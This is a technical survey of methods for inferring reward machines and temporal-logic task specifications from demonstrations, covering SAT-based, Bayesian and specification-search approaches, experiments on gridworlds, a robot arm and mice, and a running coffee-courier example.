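Σ_{s′} p(s′ | s, a) [ δᵣ(u, L(s′)) + γV(s′, u′) ] − V(s, u) = λ log π(a | s, u)

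The right-hand side comes from the expert's behaviour, and the unknowns are the rewards δᵣ and the values V. The corridor has four reachable pairs and two actions, so there are eight equations in ten unknowns (six rewards and four values), and many solutions. One is the original reward of 1 for a delivery. Another gives 0.9 for picking up a coffee, −0.1 for each further step with the coffee in hand, and nothing for delivering it. An expert would behave identically under either, so the method is guaranteed only to find a machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one in the given environment.

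### How long the histories must be

An observer who has studied histories of up to l labels might worry about longer ones. Perhaps the expert treats every tenth delivery differently, and nobody has watched for long enough to notice. Shehab and colleagues prove that there is a depth beyond which no such surprise is possible. If the environment has |S| states and the true machine has at most u_max nodes, it is enough to know the prefix tree policy to depth

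|S| · u_max²

A machine that satisfies every negative example up to this depth also satisfies all the longer ones. The observer has to know u_max, or at least an upper bound on it.

The proof works by cutting loops out of long walks. Suppose a learned machine fits every negative example up to this depth but fails on a longer pair. Then two long walks end in the same state and the expert behaves differently after them, but the learned machine sends both to the same node. If the true machine and the learned machine run side by side along each walk, every step has a combination of the environment's state, the true machine's node and the learned machine's node. At most |S| · u_max² such combinations exist.

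A walk of more than |S| · u_max² steps must therefore repeat a combination. Cutting out everything between the two occurrences leaves a possible walk, because the state is the same at both, and both machines still finish in the same nodes as before. Repeated cuts bring each walk within the bound. Since neither machine's final nodes have changed, the expert still behaves differently after the two shortened walks, and the learned machine still sends both walks to one node. But the shortened walks are then a negative example within the depth that the learned machine was supposed to fit, which is a contradiction.

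For the corridor with two nodes, the formula gives a depth of 12, though 4 was enough. The gap is much wider in the paper's own tests, which used an exactly known policy:

| Task | States | Node limit | Depth in the theorem | Depth used | Negative examples | SAT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol of four rooms | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 7,264 | 0.81 s |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | 241,435 | 2.86 s |
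| Block stacking | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 31,656 | 0.56 s |

In the patrol task, an agent on a four-by-four grid has to visit rooms A, B, C and D in order, and it sometimes slips into a neighbouring cell. At depth 6, the solver found six machines, all of them the true machine with its nodes renamed. An observer can stop lengthening the histories once every machine within the node limit that fits the negative examples is a renaming of the same one. The true machine always fits those examples, so longer histories can't change the answer.

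The hallway version has fewer states but needed longer histories, because to reach the last node of the machine the agent has to produce at least A, H, B, H, C, where H is the hallway, instead of A, B, C. So the depth an observer needs in practice depends on how far apart the relevant events are, which the theorem's formula doesn't capture.

The non-stuttering assumption lets the observer collapse repeated labels and keep only the shortest of many equivalent negative examples. Without it, the same test on the patrol task produced 168,341 negative examples and the solver took 6.97 seconds. Shehab and colleagues report that the assumption saved more time in writing the constraints than in solving them.

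Even so, the number of histories usually grows exponentially with depth. In a 2026 follow-up, which also infers the labels, Shehab and colleagues avoid listing them all by choosing which histories to ask the expert about. They look for pairs of histories that about half of the remaining candidate machines send to the same node and the rest send to different nodes. In the corridor at depth 3, the histories (C, n) and (C, n, O, n) split the three remaining candidates, since only the machine with inexhaustible coffee sends both to the same node. That machine is ruled out if the expert acts differently after the two histories, but the observer learns nothing definite if the expert acts the same way, because two different nodes can produce the same behaviour.

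### Estimating the policy from demonstrations

An observer normally has recorded demonstrations, not the expert's exact action probabilities, so Shehab and colleagues extend the method to demonstrations in the journal version of the 2025 paper. The observer estimates the probability of each action in a given state after a given label sequence by counting how often the expert took it there and dividing by the number of visits. Since the expert takes every action some of the time, every possible history will eventually appear in the data.

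The observer needs to know when a difference between two estimates is too large to be due to chance, as with the random rewards that Dohmen and colleagues studied. Suppose the expert has four actions, and in some state the estimates are (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) after one history and (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) after another. The distance between them, which is the sum of the absolute differences, is 1.2.

An inequality that Weissman and colleagues published in 2003 limits how far an estimate is likely to be from the truth. For an estimate based on N visits, with probability at least 1 − α/2, the distance from the true probabilities is less than

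ε(N) = √( (2/N) · ln( 2(2^|A| − 2) / α ) )

where |A| is the number of actions. If both estimates are within their margins and the true probabilities are equal, the estimates can't be further apart than the two margins added together. The observer therefore declares a negative example only if the distance exceeds ε(N) + ε(N′), and the chance of a false alarm is then at most α.

With four actions and α = 0.001, the logarithm is ln 28,000, or about 10.24. If both histories have the same number of visits, N, each margin must be below 0.6, so N must exceed 2 × 10.24 / 0.36, which requires at least 57 visits to each history. Smaller differences take many more visits to detect, with a distance of 0.1 requiring about 8,200 to each history.

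All these visits must be to the same state after the same history. If a history occurs once in 10,000 demonstrations, collecting 57 visits takes about 570,000 demonstrations. Most long histories are rare, so a small set of demonstrations yields negative examples mainly from the first few steps of the task.

### When one comparison is wrong

The limit α applies to a single comparison, and an observer may make many thousands. At α = 0.05, which Shehab and colleagues used for block stacking, 10,000 comparisons between histories that lead to the same node could produce up to 500 false negative examples without breaking the guarantee. The inequality is conservative, so the actual number is probably much lower, but even one false example can seriously damage the inference.

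Suppose that, by chance, the courier seems to behave differently after n and after O, n, although both lead to u₀ in the coffee machine. The observer now has three sequences (n; O, n; and C, n) that must all lead to different nodes, so the machine needs at least three. If u_max is 2, the solver finds no solution. If u_max is larger, the search moves on to three nodes and returns a machine that encodes a distinction the expert never made. A false difference between O, n and O, O, n would directly contradict the non-stuttering assumption, so no machine of any size would fit.

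Shehab and colleagues handle this with weighted MAX-SAT, in which the solver looks for an assignment that maximises the total weight of the constraints it satisfies, even if it violates some of them. The rules that make the variables describe a valid machine must still hold. The solver may violate the constraint from a negative example, but that example's weight is then left out of the total.

In the corridor at depth 3, there are 12 true negative examples. If we add the false one between n and O, n and give all 13 the same weight, the coffee machine breaks only the false example. Any two-node machine that satisfies the false example must send n and O, n to different nodes. Each of the three histories after which the courier has coffee (C, n; C, C, n; and n, C, n) then shares a node with one or the other, so the machine breaks at least three true examples. The coffee machine breaks fewer,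 so the solver chooses it and discards the false example.

This works as long as the errors are scattered, but they may not be, because each estimate is used in many comparisons. If only the estimate for n is wrong, the observer may find false differences between n and all three other histories without coffee. The coffee machine then violates three examples, and so does a wrong machine that groups n with the coffee histories. With equal weights, the solver could return either. Giving more weight to examples based on more data can break such ties.

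MAX-SAT also changes the search for the smallest machine. Every size now has a best machine, and extra nodes never increase the weight of the broken examples. The observer can therefore no longer stop at the first size that works, and has to either fix the number of nodes or choose a penalty for each additional node.

### Tests on simulated demonstrations

In the block-stacking task, a robot moves three coloured blocks between three piles. It chooses a pile to take from and a pile to put the block on, which gives nine actions. Three of the 60 possible arrangements have labels of their own, a, b and c, and the robot earns a reward for producing them in that order. Shehab and colleagues simulated demonstrations of 20 steps each and counted the machines that fitted them:

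| Demonstrations | Negative examples | Machines that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 84 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 226 | 12 |
| 5,000 | 304 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 456 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 1,965 | 4 |
| 1,000,000 | 6,242 | 2 |

Every machine appears twice in the last column, because two of its three nodes can swap names. So after 5,000 demonstrations, only one machine remained besides the true one, and the two differed in a single transition. If the robot has built a and then b, and then goes back to a, the true machine keeps the robot's progress, while the other sends it back a stage. Ruling out the other machine took between 100,000 and a million demonstrations, so nearly all the data went into settling what happens after this unusual detour.

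Shehab and colleagues set λ to 1 and γ to 0.9, which made the expert in these demonstrations far from skilful. In the corridor, an expert with these settings and a reward of 1 would turn towards the coffee machine only about 60% of the time when it had no coffee, and towards the office about 65% of the time when it had coffee. At α = 0.05, an observer would need about 150 visits to each history to tell these two policies apart, compared with 10 for the expert with λ = 0.1.

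But a skilful expert shows the observer fewer kinds of history. The courier with λ = 0.1 hardly ever walks into the wall beside the coffee machine, so the observer rarely sees what it does after C, C, n. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes the same difficulty for an agent that learns a reward machine while exploiting it. The agent's traces concentrate on near-optimal paths, so the paper derives extra examples from the reward machine the agent is already using. An observer watching an unfamiliar agent has no such machine to start from. The high noise in the block-stacking experiment made some comparisons harder, but it also produced a range of histories that a competent worker would seldom provide.

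### A robot arm and real mice

Shehab and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated two-joint robot arm that had to reach three poses. The arm's movements are continuous, so they divided the joint angles into steps of 10 degrees and the angular velocities into steps of 0.25 radians per second, which gave about 17.4 million states. Each action combined one of five torque levels at each joint, for 25 actions in total.

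The expert was a neural network trained with PPO for 20 million time steps. Episodes lasted 160 steps instead of the original 50, to leave time for all three poses. The arm also had to start from varied positions, because an agent trained only from a nearly straight arm did the task badly. The observer then worked from a million trajectories.

The researchers present the result as evidence that the approach extends beyond small grids. The theorem offers no support at this scale, because even a limit of three nodes would require histories of more than 150 million steps. The researchers also made the policy depend only on the discrete state, by choosing the arm's action as if it were at the centre of whichever cell it was in. A person, or a robot not adapted in this way, would respond to differences within a cell, and an observer could mistake some of those responses for memory.

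In their last experiment, Shehab and colleagues applied their method to 200 trajectories of real mice exploring a labyrinth, taken from recordings that Rosenberg and colleagues published in 2021. They note that earlier studies also describe the mice returning to the home state, as the inferred machine does.

The fit was weak. With so few trajectories, the mice never visited most of the states, and about 92% of the action probabilities in the estimated policy were zero. The IRL step needs the logarithm of each probability, which is undefined for zero, so the researchers raised every probability below 0.05 to that value. Most of the probabilities used to infer the reward therefore came from this adjustment and not from the mice. The policy produced by the inferred reward is at a distance of 2.66 from the estimated policy, compared with 2.97 for a uniformly random policy, so the inferred reward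 reduces the distance by only about a tenth.

Allowing a third node did not help, as one of the resulting machines had a distance of 2.71. The two figures may not be strictly comparable, because a third node adds state-node pairs to the comparison. The experiment shows that the method can run on recordings of animals, but it is poor evidence that the mice follow the inferred machine. Unlike in the simulations, there is also no true machine to check the answer against.

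### When the assumptions fail

A missing label can distort the whole inferred machine. Suppose the observer doesn't know that the coffee machine matters, so its cell is labelled n, like the middle cell. The courier turns left in the middle cell after O, n, but right after O, n, n, n, the sequence produced by walking to the coffee machine and back to the middle cell. Under the non-stuttering assumption, both sequences must lead to the same node, so no machine fits the behaviour, and the observer at least learns that something is wrong. Without the assumption, the solver finds a three-node machine that counts steps since the last visit to the office. This machine predicts the courier's behaviour perfectly in this corridor, but would fail in a longer one, where a courier can take several steps without reaching the coffee machine.

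Recent work relaxes this assumption in different ways. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* starts from traces that give only a probability for each event at each step, and samples definite traces from them. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) argues that methods for learning temporal-logic formulas should allow for uncertainty about what happened in a trace as well as whether it counts as a success. The 2026 follow-up by Shehab and colleagues does not need to be given labels. They call it a foundational step, not a complete practical solution, because it still assumes discrete states and access to the expert's policy.

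The expert also has to keep track of the machine's node without error, which a forgetful courier fails to do. In a corridor with several empty cells, the courier might become a little less sure with every step whether it has already picked up the coffee. Its behaviour in a given cell then changes gradually with the time since it left the coffee machine. With enough data, the observer can detect each change, and each one produces a new negative example. The inferred machine would need more and more nodes to describe the courier's fading memory, although the rule for earning the fee has only two. Under the non-stuttering assumption, there would again be no solution.

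A similar problem arises if the policy changes over time. When a courier improves from one demonstration to the next, the estimates average its early mistakes with its later skill, giving a policy it may never have followed. When it improves within a single long demonstration, later histories show different behaviour from earlier ones, even where the machine is in the same node. The observer may then mistake the effect of practice for a stage of the task. This is a concern for the mouse data, which come from a study by Rosenberg and colleagues titled *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*.

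## Weighing rival specifications by probability

A negative example requires a clear difference in behaviour, and with a noisy courier it may take dozens of visits to establish one. An observer with a more detailed model of the expert can learn something from every move, by computing how probable the demonstrations D would be if the expert were pursuing a candidate machine R. Bayes' rule then gives

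P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) · P(R)

The prior P(R) is the plausibility of machine R before any data, and the likelihood P(D | R) is the probability that an expert pursuing R would behave as recorded. Their product, after rescaling, is the posterior P(R | D). A move that fits a machine badly lowers that machine's posterior but doesn't rule the machine out.

### A posterior over reward machines

Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, record each demonstrated move as a triple (sᵢ, σᵢ, aᵢ), consisting of the state, the labels so far and the action. Reading σᵢ takes a candidate machine to some node uᵢ, so the triple becomes an ordinary state and action in the product of that machine with the environment. A different candidate may turn the same triple into a different pair. A standard planning algorithm then computes the optimal action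 values Q in the product, and the softmax rule gives the likelihood:

P(D | R) ∝ ∏ᵢ exp(Q(sᵢ, uᵢ, aᵢ)/λ) / Σ_b exp(Q(sᵢ, uᵢ, b)/λ)

The environment's transition probabilities cancel because they are the same for every candidate. These action values contain no entropy bonus, so the assumed expert is Boltzmann-rational.

Suppose the courier walks n, C, n, O, n, C, and the observer is comparing the coffee machine with the version in which coffee never runs out. Under the second machine, an agent that has fetched coffee once earns 1 for every step that ends in the office, so it should stay there and keep walking into the wall. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.5, the two machines give these probabilities:

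| Move | Coffee machine | Coffee never runs out |
|---|---|---|
| n to C | 71% | 96% |
| C to n | 63% | 86% |
| n to O | 75% | 98% |
| O to n | 60% | 12% |
| n to C | 71% | 2% |
| Whole walk | 14.4% | 0.21% |

The first three moves are 2.4 times as probable under the wrong machine as under the coffee machine. The wrong machine offers more reward, so each mistake would lose the agent more reward, and the softmax rule predicts fewer mistakes. The trip back for a second coffee reverses this, and the whole walk is 69 times as probable under the coffee machine as under the wrong one.

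At an error rate of 5%, the frequency test from the previous section would need about 42 visits to each of the histories (C, n) and (C, n, O, n) to tell them apart for this courier. The likelihood gets much more information from one walk because it relies on stronger assumptions. It is correct only if λ, γ and the softmax rule are correct, whereas the frequency test assumes only that the expert's behaviour depends on the state and the node.

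Topper and colleagues use a prior that favours machines that tend to stay in the same node and give no reward. Each transition has probability 3/5 of staying in the same node and 3/4 of giving no reward, and the other nodes and rewards share the remaining probability equally. With two nodes, moving to the other node has probability 2/5, so replacing a move with a self-transition multiplies the prior by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. The coffee machine has four self-transitions and the machine that flips on every n has two, so this part of the prior favours the coffee machine by a factor of 1.5² = 2.25.

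But the machine whose coffee never runs out has five self-transitions, so its prior probability is 1.5 times the coffee machine's. After the walk in the table, the posterior odds are still 69/1.5, or 46 to 1, in favour of the coffee machine. The prior's preference for self-transitions is stronger in larger machines because more nodes share the 2/5. The factor is 3 with three nodes and 4.5 with four.

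### Searching for the most probable machine

Earlier Bayesian methods for inverse reinforcement learning sampled many rewards from the posterior and averaged them. It isn't clear what the average of two reward machines would be, so Topper and colleagues look for the single most probable one. With three nodes, four labels and two possible rewards, there are 6¹² candidate machines, or more than two billion, and scoring each one requires solving a planning problem.

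They search by simulated annealing. The algorithm starts from a random machine R, changes some of its transitions and rewards at random to get R′, and moves to R′ with probability

min( 1, (P(D | R′)/P(D | R))^(1/T) · P(R′)/P(R) )

The temperature T starts high and then falls. While it is high, the search often accepts worse machines, so it can leave a poor region. Changing one entry at a time proved too small a step, so the final version changes about half of the entries at each step at first and only one or two by the end.

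Ordinary annealing would apply T to the prior as well. Topper and colleagues apply it only to the likelihood because they set λ to 0.02, which makes the likelihood ratios so extreme that the prior would otherwise have no influence. They also stop lowering T while it is still well above 1, and choose the final machine by the same softened score. In their coffee experiment T stops at 300, so 10,000 recorded moves count for about as much as 33 would at T = 1.

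This gives the prior far more influence than Bayes' rule would. With λ = 0.02, the five-move walk favours the coffee machine over its inexhaustible rival by a factor of about e¹⁴⁵. Taking the 300th root reduces that factor to 1.6, which barely outweighs the prior's factor of 1.5 in favour of the rival.

### What the three gridworlds tested

The first test world comes from earlier work on the same problem. An agent has to reach a recharging station without touching lava, and if it steps in water it must dry off before recharging. The second is the original office task, with one coffee delivery and decorations to avoid. The third changes what the office's coffee machines produce: one makes strong coffee, which earns 2 on delivery, and the other makes weak coffee, which earns 1. In each world, the researchers trained a learner on the inferred machine and compared its average return over 100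 episodes with the expert's:

| World | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's return | Learner's return | Inferred machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recharge | 3 | 1,000 of 25 steps | 1.0 | 1.0 | lacks the rule about being wet |
| Coffee | 3 | 100 of 100 steps | 0.55 | 0.68 | correct |
| Two coffees | 4 | 300 of 100 steps | 1.37 | 2.0 | one wrong transition |

The learner can beat the expert because the expert is noisy and the learner isn't. For example, it always delivers the strong coffee.

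Return was the main measure of success, but a learner can earn the maximum return with an incorrect machine. In the recharge world, the learner did so with a machine that wrongly rewards recharging while wet. The expert rarely got wet, so the demonstrations contained little evidence about that rule, and the best route doesn't cross water, so the mistake didn't lower the return. The same learner would fail if water covered the route. The error was found because the paper's supplement also compares the inferred machines with the true ones.

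The algorithm also received the correct number of nodes and the set of possible reward values. The experiments therefore don't show whether it could discover how much memory a task needs. Topper and colleagues leave that question to future work.

### Doing better than chance

*Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) scores specifications without computing an expert's policy for each one. Its specifications only divide traces into successes and failures. Let p be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a specification, and q the probability that random actions would satisfy it. To model the demonstrator, the paper takes each trace's probability under random actions and multiplies it by p/q if the trace succeeds, or by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it fails. The modelled demonstrator therefore succeeds with probability p, and the model assumes nothing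 else about its preferences.

With N demonstrations, the logarithm of the likelihood, compared with random behaviour, is

N · [ p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ]

The bracket measures how far the demonstrator's success rate is from chance. Take four random moves from the middle cell of the corridor, which give 16 equally likely walks. Eleven of them visit the office and three deliver coffee. If every demonstration is the walk n, C, n, O, n, the scores are:

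| Specification | Demonstrations that satisfy it | Random walks that satisfy it | Support per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Visit the office | 100% | 69% | 0.37 |
| Fetch coffee, then visit the office | 100% | 19% | 1.67 |
| Follow exactly this walk | 100% | 6% | 2.77 |

Every demonstration and every random walk satisfies "anything is allowed", so that specification gains no support. This prevents trivially true specifications from being selected. The method also tolerates failed demonstrations. If one in ten doesn't deliver the coffee, support for the coffee specification falls from 1.67 to 1.20.

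The formula measures how far a demonstrator's success rate is from chance in either direction, so "never deliver coffee" would get the same 1.67 as "deliver coffee". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues exclude "never deliver coffee" by assuming that a demonstrator satisfies the true specification at least as often as a random agent would.

The last row of the table shows a more serious problem. Among specifications that every demonstration satisfies, the strictest always ranks highest, and the strictest possible one just lists the demonstrations. Varied demonstrations help, since support for "follow exactly this walk" would drop to 0.73 if half of them delivered the coffee by another route. Without such variety, the observer has to restrict the candidates or use a prior that penalises long descriptions.

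In their recharge world experiment, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues limited the candidates to 930 specifications generated by a small grammar. The robot started with the rules that it had to recharge and avoid lava. From five demonstrations, the method correctly inferred the remaining rule, about not recharging while wet.

The slowest step is computing q, which took 0.4 seconds on average and can be intractable in larger problems. The search avoids many of these computations by using known implications between specifications. If one specification implies another and both accept the same demonstrations, the stricter one scores at least as high, so the search can skip computing q for the other. The method computed q for 172 of the 930 candidates and finished in about 95 seconds.

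But this method first requires working out which specifications imply which, and 930 candidates form about 432,000 pairs. Topper and colleagues didn't run it on their own problems because they estimated that comparing the trillions of pairs among their millions of machines would take weeks or months. No experiment measured which method infers better specifications, so their claim to compare favourably with it rests on the size of the search space and on their ability to learn rewards other than 0 and 1.

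### Judging choices instead of outcomes

The 2017 score depends only on whether each attempt succeeded, so a failed attempt counts against the true task even if bad luck caused it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019), in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, score the individual choices instead. Their model expert follows the entropy-regularised softmax rule and receives one reward at the end of a successful trace. For each candidate specification, they adjust the size of the reward until the model expert succeeds as often as the demonstrator did, so they don't have to fix the expert's noise level in advance.

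Both models ranked candidate tasks using a single demonstration, in which wind pushed an agent off course and it failed at its task of reaching a yellow tile while avoiding red ones. The earlier model ranked this true task last, below each of its two parts and below "anything is allowed". Under the new model, the demonstration was more than three times as probable given the true task as given any of these alternatives. The candidates and data were the same, so the different rankings came only from how each model represented the expert.

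The expert's choice may depend on the whole history, so the calculation can require a lot of computation. With four actions, two possible outcomes for each and ten steps, there are 8¹⁰ histories, more than a billion. Most of the branches are equivalent for determining success, so Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia merge them into a decision diagram. In their test on the recharge world, each diagram had at most 1,913 nodes and took about two seconds or less to build.

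That test used six demonstrations, one of which failed, and compared eight specifications. The table gives the logarithm of each one's likelihood relative to "anything is allowed":

| Specification | Relative log likelihood |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 |
| Avoid lava, don't recharge while wet | −2 |
| Anything is allowed | 0 |
| Recharge, avoid lava | 4 |
| Recharge | 5 |
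| Recharge, don't recharge while wet | 15 |
| All three rules | 27 |

The demonstrations are e¹² (about 160,000) times as probable under the complete task as under the runner-up. Yet two of the task's three rules, taken alone, score worse than no rule. Adding "avoid lava" to "recharge" lowers the score slightly, but adding it once the rule about being wet is in place raises the score by 12. A search that builds a specification one rule at a time could therefore reject a correct rule by trying it too early.

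Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia left open how to choose which specifications to score. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, use the surprising parts of a demonstration to guide that choice. Suppose the current guess is "visit the office" and the courier starts by turning left. That turn would be less surprising if walking straight to the office counted as a failure. The method therefore adds the trace of the straight walk, n, O, to a list of supposed failures and looks for a small automaton that fits the list. This turns inference from behaviour into the easier problem of learning from labelled traces, but the labels are guesses that the method can later withdraw. The researchers report that it finds a suitable automaton from one or two demonstrations.

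### Temporal-logic formulas from a template

A third approach requires neither a planner nor a model of the environment. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) infers a formula of linear temporal logic whose clauses state which conditions must always hold, which subtasks must eventually be complete, and which subtasks must come before others. The observer supplies the list of possible conditions and subtasks, and the method infers which clauses belong in the formula. The prior over orderings can allow one fixed sequence, several independent sequences or a branching structure.

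A formula with k clauses divides the possible outcomes into 2ᵏ cases, which the likelihood treats as equally probable, and only one case satisfies every clause. Each additional clause that a demonstration satisfies therefore doubles the formula's likelihood. A demonstration that violates the formula has a small fixed probability. *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) explains this as the size principle, by which data that fit both a restrictive and a permissive hypothesis favor the restrictive one.

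Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues' score follows the same principle, but it takes the probability of success by chance from the actual environment. Replacing that probability with one half for every clause saves a lot of computation, but it can add clauses that no walk could violate. For example, every walk that starts in the middle cell satisfies the clause "visit the middle cell". The coin-toss likelihood still doubles with each demonstration, so after ten demonstrations it is 1,024 times higher with the clause than without it. The extra clause does no harm in the corridor, but in a building with a direct route from the coffee machine to the office, the inferred formula would reject a good delivery that took that route.

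Shah and colleagues report over 90% similarity between the inferred and true specifications, in a synthetic task and when people set a real dinner table. An extended version, *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2021), also learns from examples of unacceptable behaviour. In combat flying exercises with many aircraft, its classifications agreed well with the judgements of an expert acting as mission commander. Because the method keeps a probability for each formula, it can also give a degree of confidence that a new attempt is acceptable.

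### Rewards that switch during a demonstration

All these methods assume that one specification governs the whole demonstration. But an animal may want water for a while and then want to explore. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency for Characterizing Animal Behaviors* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) models this with hidden modes, each with its own reward. The next mode depends on the current mode and, in the full model, on where the animal is. The reward within a mode may depend on the last few states.

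The method alternates between two steps. It uses the current rewards to estimate how probable each mode is at every moment, then adjusts the rewards to make the recorded actions more probable, weighting each mode by those estimates. It uses no prior over machines, but the softmax rule again connects rewards to behaviour.

A mode resembles a node of a reward machine. Two modes, "wants coffee" and "wants the office", could reproduce the courier's behaviour if reaching either place switched the mode. But with a reward machine, the expert fetches coffee because it plans to deliver it, whereas the agent in "wants coffee" plans only for that mode's reward. An observer using the switching model would therefore conclude that reaching the coffee machine is rewarding in itself.

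Ke and colleagues first simulated an agent that alternated between going home and visiting a water port, which gave water only once per visit. Only the full model, with location-dependent switching and a reward that depended on the last two states, recovered the true rewards accurately. They then used recordings of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth of 127 locations, from the Rosenberg and colleagues study that Shehab and colleagues also used. The labyrinth's port gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

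Three modes, which the researchers named water, home and explore, fitted the mice's behaviour best. In the explore mode, a mouse at the port had an inferred reward of 1.0 for leaving and 0.4 for staying. Both kinds of history dependence improved predictions on the held-out 20% of trajectories. Longer histories improved predictions further but hardly changed the inferred modes.

The better predictions are good evidence that the mice's choices depended on more than their current location, but weaker evidence that the reward did. A mouse with an unchanging desire for water would also leave an empty port, and the state records where the mouse is but not whether the port has refilled. As with the shut office door, the choices could depend on history because the surroundings do, even if the reward does not.

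A second dataset gave the opposite result. In recordings of mice moving freely in an empty arena, where the states were behaviours such as sniffing and grooming, a reward based on the last two states predicted held-out data less well than one based on the present state. Ke and colleagues suggest that merging repeated behaviours, which removed their duration from the data, may have hidden the effect of history, or that the mice's behaviour may not have depended on history. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) lets the reward's weights change over time instead of using discrete switches.

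### When the prior or the expert model is wrong

More data can correct a prior that favours the wrong specification, as long as the prior doesn't rule out the right one and the two predict different behaviour. If they predict the same behaviour, more data leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. In the corridor, one trip back to the coffee machine was enough to outweigh the higher prior probability of inexhaustible coffee, at least before any softening of the likelihood.

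Data can't correct a prior that gives the true rule no probability. This happens if the observer fixes the number of nodes too low or uses the template of Shah and colleagues. Their ordering clause for coffee and office forbids visiting the office before fetching coffee. The walk n, O, n, C, n, O violates it, although the courier earns the fee at the end. A competent courier seldom visits the office empty-handed, so the demonstrations would fit the stricter rule almost perfectly, and nothing would show the observer that it was wrong.

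If the observer's model of the expert is wrong, more data can make the inference worse. Suppose the courier is nearly flawless, with λ = 0.1, but the observer assumes λ = 0.5. A rival machine gives a reward of 1 for collecting the coffee and another 1 for delivering it. The courier would gain more from each correct move under this rival, so the observer would expect fewer slips. A flawless round trip has a probability of 40% under the rival and 20% under the coffee machine, so each such trip doubles the odds of the rival relative to the coffee machine.

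If the only possible rewards are 0 and 1, Topper and colleagues' prior makes a machine less probable by a factor of 3 if it has an extra reward. Two flawless trips are enough to outweigh this penalty. After ten, the odds are more than 300 to 1 in favour of the false conclusion that the courier is rewarded for collecting coffee. If the observer assumed the correct λ, the courier's slips would reveal the mistake, because the real courier walks into the wall at the office about 11% of the time and the rival machine predicts that this would happen less than 1% of the time.

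Topper and colleagues warn of this effect and recommend assuming a less noisy expert if the chosen machine fits the data poorly. But at λ = 0.02, a single wrong turn in the middle cell without coffee is about five billion times less probable than the right one under the coffee machine, so one lapse could outweigh many correct deliveries. The high temperature in their search reduces this danger but gives the prior more weight. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia avoid choosing λ by matching the demonstrator's success rate, but one or two demonstrations are too few to measure that rate well, so the observer has to guess it.

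No value of λ helps if the courier departs from the best route out of habit instead of through random slips. A courier might always touch the left wall before turning round, for reasons unrelated to the fee. The softmax rule treats each touch as a separate slip, so after repeated trips, a machine with an extra node that pays for touching the wall soon becomes more probable than the correct machine. The larger machine would predict this courier's behaviour well but be wrong about what earns the fee.

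The posterior does not reveal such errors, because it only compares the candidates with one another, and the best of a bad set can still have a probability close to 1. Predicting held-back demonstrations, as Ke and colleagues did, tests whether the most probable candidate describes the behaviour at all. But the machine that rewards touching the wall would pass that test. To detect this error, the observer would need to know what rewards the courier received, or see what the courier does when touching the wall means missing a delivery.

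## When the relevant events are not named in advance

An observer who labels the corridor's cells C, O and n has already decided that only visits to the coffee machine and the office can matter, and only has to infer how they affect the reward. In a real building, the observer may not know which of a thousand places and objects affect the reward, and finding out can take most of the effort.

### What a labelling function gives away

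The number of ways to connect k nodes, k^(km), grows exponentially with the number of labels m. For example, a task on a four-by-four grid divided into four rooms might need four nodes. If the observer knows that only the room matters, four labels are enough and there are about 4.3 billion ways to connect the nodes. If every cell needs its own label, there are 16 labels and about 3 × 10³⁸ ways.

Shared labels also let an observer apply evidence from one place to another. If two coffee machines in a building share a label, an observer who sees one delivery from the first knows what to expect from the second, but if they have separate labels, the observer has to see an agent use both machines.

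A label can itself contain the memory that the observer is looking for. If one label is "in the office with coffee", a one-node machine reproduces every reward in the coffee task. The label "at B with the passenger" had the same effect in the taxi experiments of Neider and colleagues.

Hyde and Santos argue that much of the earlier work does not generalise because it needs a labelling function. Their method needs only the recorded states, actions and rewards.

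### Finding hidden triggers in recorded rewards

The method starts from reward conflicts, where the same step earns different rewards. In the walk n, O, n, C, n, O, n, O, for example, the step into the office earns 0, 1 and 0. The conflict disappears if the machine is in one node before the rewarded step and in another before the two unrewarded ones. The method therefore tries to assign a node to every moment of every trace so that no conflict remains.

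Hyde and Santos write this search as an integer linear programme, which consists of linear constraints on whole-number variables and a linear quantity to minimise. The variable x(t, i, j) is 1 if the machine moves from node i to node j during recorded step t, and 0 otherwise. There are five kinds of constraint:

- Each step has exactly one pair of nodes, so Σᵢ Σⱼ x(t, i, j) = 1.
- Every trace starts in the first node.
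- Each step starts in the node where the previous one ended, so Σᵢ x(t, i, j) = Σₖ x(t + 1, j, k) for every node j.
- If the same state, action and next state occur twice from the same node, the machine moves to the same next node both times.
- If they occur twice with the same pair of nodes, they earn the same reward both times.

The solver starts with two nodes and adds another whenever it finds no solution. Among solutions of the same size, it picks one with the fewest hidden triggers. A hidden trigger is a step (s, a, s′) that moves the machine to a different node. The solver counts each combination of step and node once, however often it occurs in the traces.

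The observer extracts the machine from the solution by listing these triggers and the rewards for each step and node. Steps that trigger nothing and always earn the same reward are uneventful. The list therefore serves as the missing labelling function.

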